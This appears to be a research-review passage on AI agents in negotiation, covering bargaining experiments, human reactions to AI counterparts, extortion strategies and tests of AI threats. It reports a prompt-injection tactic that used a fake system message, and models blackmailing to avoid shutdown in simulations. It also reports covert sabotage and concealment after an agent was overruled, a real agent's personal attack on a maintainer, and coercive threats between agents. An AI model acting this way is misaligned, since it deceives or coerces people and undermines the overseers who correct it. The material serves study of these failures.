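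Some of the advantage seems to come from the opening price. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer both times.

The gains almost vanish if both sides have the better model. According to these estimates, giving the seller Opus raises the price by $2.68 and giving the buyer Opus lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. When only one side has Opus, the other side gets a worse price. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than double the table's estimate of $2.45, probably in part because the two groups of buyers bought different things.

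People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. In a survey afterwards, they rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could have been chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is weak evidence that they could not tell, because in a group this small, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to count as more than chance by the usual standard. Still, someone who loses $2.50 on a box of books has no obvious way of finding out. Anthropic worries that, in a real economy, people with weaker agents could fall behind without realising it.

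No person bargained in any of these markets, so the price gaps apply to people whose agents face better agents. A person who bargained directly with Opus might do better or worse than Haiku did. We also can't infer from the gaps how much a far more capable agent would win. Bargaining normally moves the price only between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay, and that range is small for second-hand goods with a median price of $12. A very persuasive agent might get past that limit by changing what the buyer thinks an item is worth.

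### Whether instructions matter as much as the model

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice because they would be dealing with colleagues. These instructions made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied another market and found that how people prompted their agents did affect the results.

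Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, points in the same direction. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, the instructions still had some effect, with more assertive agents doing slightly better and cooperative ones accepting books that their owners liked less.

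These agents' main limitation was how little they knew about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners' preferences. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard that he already had. Better haggling would not have prevented that, but a more capable agent might have asked better questions in the interview.

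### Ruthless and friendly agents

In a competition run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins, instructions could affect the results much more. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which 253 people from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so no one had the advantage of a better model. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The final paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 and covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

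One entrant called its agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it that only winning mattered, not fairness. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that the agent struggled to win much because other agents routinely walked away without a deal. Many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

The researchers scored every set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Warm agents reached deals more often. They also earned more points in the tenancy and job negotiations, partly because those negotiations covered several issues, and agreeing on all of them created value that both sides could share. But among all negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant ones got more.

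Frequent deals can make up for worse terms. The competition's overall winner reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations in the earlier version of the study. If such an agent took half of every surplus of 100, it would average 40.5 per negotiation. A harsher agent that reached agreement only half the time would have to take 81 from each deal to match it. An agent can also be both friendly and demanding. One called "Therapist 2.0" did well at both building rapport and getting value. Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to get as much value as it could from the deal.

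This is good evidence against the idea that AI agents will become ruthless because ruthlessness works. But ruthless agents failed because the others could leave, and the researchers had told every agent that it was free to do so. A tenant with nowhere else to live does not have that freedom, and an agent that could recognise such tenants might be ruthless with them and friendly to everyone else. The competition also tested only single encounters, so it doesn't show how reputation would affect either style.

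One of the most successful tactics was prompt injection, which means planting text that another AI system mistakes for instructions it should follow. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent the other side what looked like a system message, asking it to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the answers would stay hidden. It then pressed for terms close to the final offer. In the earlier version of the study, this agent won more for itself than any other, but it ranked in the bottom 4% on its counterparts' ratings of the experience. Newer models may resist the trick better than GPT-4o mini did. A person probably wouldn't fall for it, but could still lose money if they sent an AI agent to bargain for them.

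The researchers also let people bargain with the agents. By the time of the earlier version, 259 people had taken part in 1,550 negotiations. Their ratings of how the negotiation felt were moderately correlated with AI counterparts' ratings (r = 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match). This suggests that people and AI agents object to much the same conduct, but how pleasant someone found a negotiation is a poor guide to how much money they got from it.

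## How people respond when the other bargainer is an AI

A payoff-maximising agent's best offer depends on what people will refuse, and people may treat a machine's offer differently from a person's. The agent has to offer more if a low offer annoys people more when it comes from software, and can keep more if it annoys them less. AI agents will also receive offers, so how much people are willing to give them matters too. Many of the experiments described so far can't show how people respond to an AI bargainer, because AI agents bargained with each other or, as in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading study, people and AI agents played in separate groups.

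### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people at the University of Osaka, most of them undergraduates, divide 100 points in up to three stages. Player 1 makes an offer. If Player 2 refuses it, Player 2 makes a counter-offer, and if Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a final offer. If Player 2 refuses again, both get nothing. With each new stage, points keep only 60% of their value for Player 1 and 40% for Player 2.

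If both players care only about money, backward induction gives the result:

- In stage 3, Player 2 would accept next to nothing, so Player 1 would keep almost all 100 points. After two delays these are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.
- In stage 2, Player 2 therefore has to offer Player 1 something worth 36. That takes 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. Player 2 keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4, or 16.
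- In stage 1, Player 1 only has to match that 16, and so offers 16 and keeps 84.

The researchers split the participants into three groups of 26. People in the first group bargained with each other. People in the second bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. In the third group, each person had a 50% chance of being paid what GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against somebody else, instead of their own earnings. The AI's earnings could therefore go to another participant. To avoid prompting people to be kind, the researchers told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings.

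Everyone played ten rounds, switching roles at random, and one round counted for pay.

| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI whose earnings may go to a participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
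| People's average earnings as Player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings as Player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and they proposed an even split a third as often. But hardly anyone offered as little as 16, even to a machine whose points were worthless.

Fu and colleagues think people care less about being fair to an AI. People may also have guessed correctly what it would accept. In separate tests, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 every possible offer 100 times. It accepted 30% of the time at 24 points, 62% at 30, 84% at 34 and 98% at 38. When it refused, it usually offered Player 1 the 60 points that the theory predicts, which are worth 36 after the delay. A Player 1 who takes that counter-offer therefore averages

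- 70 × 0.62 + 36 × 0.38 = 57.1 by offering 30
- 66 × 0.84 + 36 × 0.16 = 61.2 by offering 34
- 62 × 0.98 + 36 × 0.02 = 61.5 by offering 38

The average human offer of 38 was close to the most profitable offer. People facing the AI were somewhat more likely to say that they had tried to find the lowest offer it would accept. So the lower offers could come from weaker concern for fairness, good guesses about what the AI would accept, or both.

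As a responder, GPT-5.4 did not maximise its payoff. It turned down many offers in the twenties, even though it could expect only about 16 if it refused. As Player 1, it opened by offering 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. When the researchers asked for its reasons in separate runs, it mostly mentioned the cost of delay and rarely equality. In one answer, it worked out that a responder should accept anything from 17 up, then offered 40 to make acceptance attractive.

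Because the AI nearly always offered 40, the experiment shows how people respond to a slightly unfair offer from an AI, but not to a very unfair one. Player 2 could not gain by refusing 40, because even if Player 1 then gave up all 100 points, those points would be worth only 40 to Player 2. People in the second group still refused about one in seven low offers, which must have been either punishment or a mistake.

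These refusals almost disappeared in the later rounds. In rounds six to ten, people were significantly more likely to accept a low offer from the AI than from a person. Afterwards, those who had played against people reported more anger, and more of them said they had retaliated against unfair offers.

A payoff-maximising agent would probably notice and start offering less. If everyone accepts 40, the agent keeps 60. Offering 30 would earn it more if over 86% of people accepted, even if it got nothing from the rest. GPT-5.4 couldn't learn this because it did not remember earlier rounds and its instructions contained only the rules of the game. It seems to be the newest model that people have bargained with in a published experiment of this kind, but a company would probably tune its negotiating agent much more carefully.

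The third group's behaviour is harder to interpret. People accepted almost every low offer when the AI's earnings might go to another participant, and Fu and colleagues suggest they did not want to cost that person money by refusing. But participants had heard only that an AI's earnings might determine their own pay. Some may have accepted because everyone would do better if the AIs earned more, or because they wrongly thought the points might come back to them. Most said they understood the rule, and many said it had little effect on their decisions.

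### Whether people are harder on low offers from an AI

Older experiments suggested that people would be more forgiving of machines than of other people. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people rejected unfair ultimatum offers more often from a person than from a computer. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that they rejected many of the computer's offers too. No one would credit that computer with intentions, however, and experiments with more sophisticated AI opponents have had mixed results.

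*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the opposite of the 2003 result. Over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game, people were more likely to reject an offer that gave them the smaller share if it came from an AI, and they felt worse about it. They were less likely to reject an AI's offer that gave them the larger share.

People may even give up money to avoid bargaining with an AI. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) let responders choose whether to bargain with a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI acting alone for a person. Most of the responders among the 480 participants chose a human opponent, and they demanded more to make a deal with the AI. Even those who expected to earn the most from the AI overwhelmingly avoided it.

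In contrast, *Ultimatum Bargaining* by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Their behaviour generally didn't depend on whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its gains, or on whether the researchers explained how it worked. But people were more willing to give up money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings.

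The largest of these experiments found a very small difference in what people would accept. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recruited 3,552 people, 2,905 of whom played games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the money. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 out of 10 when they knew ChatGPT had made the offer, and 4.12 when a person had. That difference, half a percent of the total, would hardly change an agent's best offer. People's own offers changed more, from 4.81 when a person would respond to 4.53 when ChatGPT would.

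They also trusted ChatGPT less. In a game where trusting the other player could benefit both, 62% chose to trust when ChatGPT would decide how to respond, compared with 74% when a person would. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with ChatGPT and 56% with a person.

### What people consider appropriate

People may refuse an offer because they are angry, or because they think refusing is the right response. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied the second possibility with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible choice in the games was, instead of playing the games themselves. They earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

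The British participants rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in different ways in the dictator game, when either a person or a language model acting for a person made the division. They rated an even split the most appropriate in both cases. But on a scale from −1 to 1, they rated giving away £4 about 0.21 lower when a language model did it than when a person did, and an even split about 0.20 lower. This suggests that they objected partly to a machine dividing the money at all.

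When the American participants rated refusals in the ultimatum game, they considered refusing a low offer from a language model about as appropriate as refusing the same offer from a person. They considered it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer, of 6 or more out of 10, from a language model than from a person, perhaps because the model was giving away its owner's money. That would be an odd reason to refuse, since the owner would then lose the rest of the money too.

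Participants also saw nothing especially wrong with a language model refusing a person's offer. This suggests that if advanced AIs turn down unfair deals, as some predict, people would not object just because the refusals came from a machine. But these participants were judging the refusal of someone else's offer, and they might have felt differently if the AI had refused theirs.

### Why the results conflict

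Some of the disagreement may depend on whether each person compared an AI with a human. The table lists the four studies whose published details show whether they did.

| Study | Response to low AI offers, compared with human ones | Did each person compare the two? | Who received the AI's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erlei and colleagues | Demanded more | Yes, by choosing an opponent | The person it acted for |
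| Dvorak and colleagues | Demanded very slightly more | Yes, by deciding for both cases | The person it acted for |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Thought refusing was about as appropriate | No | The person it acted for |
| Fu and colleagues | Accepted as often at first, then more often | No | Nobody, or possibly another participant |

People demanded more from the AI in the two studies that asked each participant about both a human and an AI, but not in the two that used separate groups. Asking someone for the minimum they would accept from a person and from ChatGPT may encourage them to give different answers. A customer bargaining with a shop's AI agent usually has no human seller to compare it with, so the studies with separate groups may be a better guide. But four studies are too few to be sure, and they differ in many other ways.

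It probably also matters who loses money when a person refuses. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, refusing the AI's offer punished the person it was bargaining for, who was in effect the other side. In the third group at Osaka, refusing could cost a bystander who had nothing to do with the offer. People could reasonably be harsher in the first case. A company's negotiating agent resembles that case more, so it would be a mistake to expect 98% of customers to accept a low offer just because a person ultimately gets the money.

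The offers also differed. GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40 out of 100, which many people will tolerate, whereas Borthakur and colleagues set out to study reactions to unfair offers in both directions. People at Osaka also lost most of the value of their points if they held out. Niszczota and Antoniou add that their participants judged a single encounter without playing it, while Borthakur and colleagues observed behaviour over many rounds. People can refuse more often out of annoyance even if they don't think refusing is more appropriate.

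These experiments do not support one general adjustment for offers made by an AI. A capable agent would have to measure how people respond in its own market, which it could do easily by varying its offers across thousands of customers.

### Smaller offers to anyone labelled AI

The evidence is more consistent on what people offer to an AI. They offered less in Osaka and in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, though Ozkes and colleagues found no general difference. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested the effect of the label alone. In three-player games, 2,234 people in the United States each saw the other two players labelled either "Human" or "AI", though every player was a person.

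Three people had to divide 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, and a deal became final once they had held to it for ten seconds. The same three played ten rounds together.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human (£0.725 a round compared with £0.879). Players did not know their own labels, so those labelled AI could not have caused this by acting like machines. The others gave them less from the start. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposal gave an average of 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI".

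Players labelled AI were also included in fewer final agreements (83.5%, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human). But about 71% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. They earned less even when all three players agreed to the division.

The gap in offers here is about 8% of the total, compared with 3.5% in Osaka and 2.8% in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. Choice of partner may explain some of the difference, because a proposer who needs only one of two partners can risk offending the other. The gap shrank to about 4% when both opponents had the same label, so that proposers could not favour a "human" over an "AI". This comparison is only a rough guide because it is between different groups.

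People may be less willing to refuse an AI's offer when a person benefits from its earnings, but there is little sign that they are more generous to the AI. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were acting for a person and others that they were acting independently. The earnings gap was £0.148 a round in the first case and £0.160 in the second, though the data don't rule out a modest effect. In Osaka, too, people offered GPT-5.4 no more when its earnings might go to another participant.

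People who send an AI agent to bargain for them may therefore get worse deals as a result, however skilled the agent is. The gap also showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds. But the players labelled AI were people and bargained like people, and people might treat a real agent better if it consistently made good offers.

### When an AI supplier got the better price

An AI does not always get a worse deal than a person would. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained over a wholesale price and quantity with language models acting as suppliers. In most versions of the experiment, the results resembled those of negotiations between people.

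The exception was a version in which the retailer bore the loss on unsold goods and the two sides could only exchange structured offers. There the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus. Persuasive talk can't explain this, because the format didn't allow it. Perhaps a retailer who is unsure how much will sell finds it hard to tell whether a price is good, while a language model can keep making sensible counter-offers. If so, AI agents would gain the most in deals that people find hard to value, such as insurance or long supply contracts, and much less when splitting a known sum.

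### Extortion when people do not know they face a program

A person can punish a single low offer by refusing it, but extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are harder to recognise because each move looks like ordinary caution or retaliation.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched 60 first-year biology students in Germany with computer programs for 60 rounds. The instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person or a program. Two programs were extortionate, and the stronger one used an extortion factor of 3, as in the earlier example.

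The other two programs were generous. If the student always cooperated, both sides earned the full payoff for mutual cooperation. If they earned less, the strongly generous program fell short of that payoff by three times as much as the student did. Against all four programs, a student who cared only about money should have cooperated in every round.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
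| --- | --- |
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

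When students cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extorter, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the extorter lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues see this resistance as costly punishment, but the students may not have realized they were being extorted. Across all four programs, they cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who just returns the treatment they receive will cooperate less with an extorter, because it defects so often.

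### Extortion when people know and have time to learn

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the German students had too little time to learn, or fought back because they thought they were playing a person. They tested both ideas with 256 students, using the strong versions of the two programs. Students played either 60 or 500 rounds, and the researchers told only some students in each group that their opponent was a computer. Each combination of length and disclosure had 32 students for each program, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

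| | Students not told | Students told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **60 rounds** | Generosity earned more | No significant difference |
| **500 rounds** | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin | Extortion earned more: 2.94 a round against 2.26 |

Extortion did better than generosity only when students both knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds to learn. In the short game, telling students that they faced a computer was enough to remove generosity's advantage. When students weren't told, generosity's advantage was larger in the long game, which is evidence against the idea that the German students would have given in to extortion if they had played for longer.

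In the long game with disclosure, students cooperated with the extorter in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extorter's average payoff was 3.13 per round, more than the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned it. Under the extorter's rule, a student earns about 1.65 per round when the extorter averages 2.94. Students facing the generous program would have earned about 2.75.

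Students cooperated with the generous program about 65% of the time in this condition, close to the 68% in the German experiment, but they cooperated with the extorter 68% of the time instead of 34%. People seem mainly to have stopped resisting extortion. This fits the later rounds in Osaka, where people became more willing to accept low offers from GPT-5.4 than from each other. In both experiments, people who knew they faced a machine seem to have gradually become less inclined to punish it and more inclined to adapt to it.

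It is less clear how far this applies to advanced AI agents. Wang and colleagues used a simple program that could not talk or change its strategy, and nobody received the money it won. People have more reason to resist an AI agent that might relent, or one that earns money for a company. The students also could not leave, unlike the agents in the MIT competition.

An agent that needs hundreds of rounds to extort people will have few opportunities to do so in ordinary shopping. It would have more in a long relationship that is hard to leave. Wang and colleagues give the example of a firm that could vary its workers' raises to reward effort while keeping most of the gain for itself.

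Whether an agent gains by admitting that it is an AI depends on the kind of bargain. In a single deal, it would do better to hide this, because people offer less to an AI. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who could not tell whether ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions treated that side as well as they treated a person. People also handed their own decisions to ChatGPT slightly more often when the other side would not find out (41% versus 38%). But an agent that meant to extort the same person for years might prefer to disclose that it is an AI.

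## Whether AI systems make threats and give in to them

The extortionate programs in the previous section never announced their threats, so students had to work them out from the programs' moves, but a language model can state a threat directly. A model that makes threats may not carry them out, and one that never makes them may still give in to them. A model may also treat people differently from other AI systems. Each of the main experiments tests only some of these behaviors, and nearly all are simulations.

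### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which language models worked as agents in invented companies and could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Models from several developers used blackmail without being asked to, at rates of up to 96%. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. The test measures whether a model makes the threat, so it doesn't show whether the model would carry it out.

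Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the blackmail probably came from a gap in Claude's training rather than from training that rewarded it. Nearly all of the safety training was chat conversations without tools, so the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent. In an unfamiliar situation, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn against people. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

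As an obvious remedy, the researchers generated thousands of near-copies of the test and trained the model on the transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over the blackmail test and two related ones. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
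| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI did the right thing in all of these examples, so the large difference between the second and third rows comes from the reasons it gave. In the last row's examples, a person describes a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These examples are much less like the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite its draft answers to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without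 that step, the rate was 19%.

Training on near-copies of the test also did little to improve behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Haiku 4.5 also had the training, so its clean score is weaker evidence than the 0% that Kutasov and colleagues report for Opus 4.5. A developer who trains a model on near-copies of a test may stop the misbehaviour in that test without fixing its cause, and may then be unable to use the test to detect the remaining problem.

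In other experiments, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

These results suggest that whether a model uses its leverage depends heavily on training. The gains persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, but they may not survive other kinds of later training. A company might, for example, reward a negotiating agent for the money it wins. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

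### Getting the same result without a threat

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. They found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

Secret sabotage can replace a threat, because an agent that can change the outcome without anyone noticing has no need to make demands. In one simulation, managers overruled a research agent that had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. Ten other models never hid interference in a total of 200 runs, though many of them openly blocked or altered the work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

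These rates do not reliably show which models are safest. The researchers kept adjusting the scenario until it produced failures, mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, the output also mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This is direct evidence that an AI agent can try to coerce a real person, though we can't tell from one incident how often this happens. The agent also bargained poorly, because doing the damage first gave him less reason to concede.

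### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose what to actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

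The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. The table shows what they did the rest of the time.

| Model | Did roughly what it announced | Went further | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Bluffing was fairly uncommon, except from Gemini. When little was at stake, Claude reliably did what it announced, which made its announcements believable. Once it reached the nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced.

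At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that gave each nuclear move a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. The rule resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". At 5% per move, the chance of at least one accident in ten moves is about 40%.

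No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of those that involved using the weapons or went further.

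### How the rules encouraged escalation

The rules of the game explain much of this. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory from the other, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. A player could only lose territory by conceding, so a player who wanted to win had no reason to concede. The rules also gave less weight to threats against cities until someone had used a nuclear weapon, and civilian deaths did not affect who won.

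The scenarios also discouraged concessions. One included a warning that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and another included a warning that hesitating would mean annihilation. In a real crisis, as in the game of chicken, both sides lose badly if neither gives way, so a concession can be the best move for the side that makes it.

The timing also made this a weak test of threats. As Payne describes the turns, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so an announcement couldn't deter the other side in the same turn. It could still affect later turns through reputation.

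The differences between models are more informative, because all three played under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, mostly by holding back. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it would play with a deadline.

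No people played, so the games cannot show whether the models would threaten a human leader or whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. But Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### When one AI agent coerces another

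Unlike Anthropic, whose tests did not tell the models to make threats, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed models to do so in *Inter-Agent Influence*, to measure how willing they were and whether the threats worked. In three of the study's settings, one agent asked a reviewer agent to approve something that broke the rules, such as insecure code. The first agent had tools that could make the reviewer worse off or put a named person at risk of harm.

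| Agent told to coerce | Runs in which it made a threat | Requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | almost none | 18% |

Gemini, Grok and Kimi also used a tool that raised the risk to the named person, in 64% to 91% of runs. In 95% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part. Across all settings, Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. Both used a punitive tool in about a quarter of their runs in these three settings, but almost always just to record that the review was holding up a release, a routine step.

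As the table shows, the agents that made the most threats did not get more approvals. Instructions to coerce raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 18.9 for instructions to persuade and 31.2 for instructions to deceive. Even the 5.7 may be too high, because an agent under these instructions could keep trying after a refusal, while in the comparison runs the first decision was final.

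When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it had not affected their decision. If that was true, the attacker gained nothing from the threat.

It is harder to tell why reviewers sometimes approved. They never gave the threat as a reason, but what a model says about its reasons can't settle the question. Nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the attacker had also argued its case. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have persuaded the reviewer or given it a way to concede without appearing to back down.

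Threats worked much better in another setting, where two agents bargained as equals over a meeting time. Agents told to coerce got their preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for agents told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the runs with coercion ended without a meeting, mostly when the other agent was Sonnet 4.6. The true rate of failure may be lower, because these negotiations had a shorter limit than the others.

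This contrast fits Schelling's point about the negotiator who has no authority to compromise. A reviewer with a written policy has little to concede, while a scheduling agent can always offer another time. Companies could therefore make their agents harder to coerce by giving them firm limits, though the agents would then lose some deals. Companies would also need to guard against lies, which worked on the reviewers much more often than threats did.

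All the targets were AI systems, and the attackers were following instructions. In the negotiations that Pan and colleagues studied, agents sometimes invented rival buyers without being told to, which suggests that they use milder pressure more readily than blackmail.

### Redirecting a threat at something harmless

If an agent sometimes refuses to give in, some threateners will carry out their threats. A surrogate goal makes this less harmful. It is an extra goal that the agent's owner gives it but doesn't care about, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. If the agent treats a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat to hurt its owner, a threatener can make the harmless threat instead, with the same chance of success.

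Suppose an AI agent handles a bakery's business dealings. A rival threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking the bakery unless it gives up its stall at the local market. The ads would cost the bakery $500 in lost sales. Giving up the stall would cost it $300 and earn the rival $200.

Now suppose the bakery's agent also has a surrogate goal. It is as likely to give in when the rival threatens to burn $95 as when the rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements. The table shows the average results of each threat.

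| Chance that the agent gives in | Rival's result: advertisements | Rival's result: burning money | Bakery's result: advertisements | Bakery's result: burning money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −$100 | −$95 | −$500 | $0 |
| 60% | $80 | $82 | −$380 | −$180 |
| 100% | $200 | $200 | −$300 | −$300 |

If the agent has a 60% chance of giving in, for example, the rival gains an average of 0.6 × $200 − 0.4 × $95 = $82 by threatening to burn money. The bakery loses $300 when its agent gives in and nothing when it refuses, so it loses $180 on average. The $5 discount gives the rival a reason to choose the harmless threat, but it also makes threats slightly more tempting. The rival gains from threatening to burn money if the agent's chance of giving in is above 32.2%, compared with 33.3% for threatening to run advertisements.

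Neither side does worse in any row of the table, and at least one does better unless the agent always gives in. This makes the change a safe Pareto improvement. As DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines the term, it is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever their original strategies were. If p stands for those strategies, f(p) for the changed ones and uᵢ for party i's payoff, then

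uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p

The parties therefore don't have to agree on what would be fair, as they would under Nash's rule, and the bakery doesn't have to work out how often to refuse, as it would under a policy of resisting threats.

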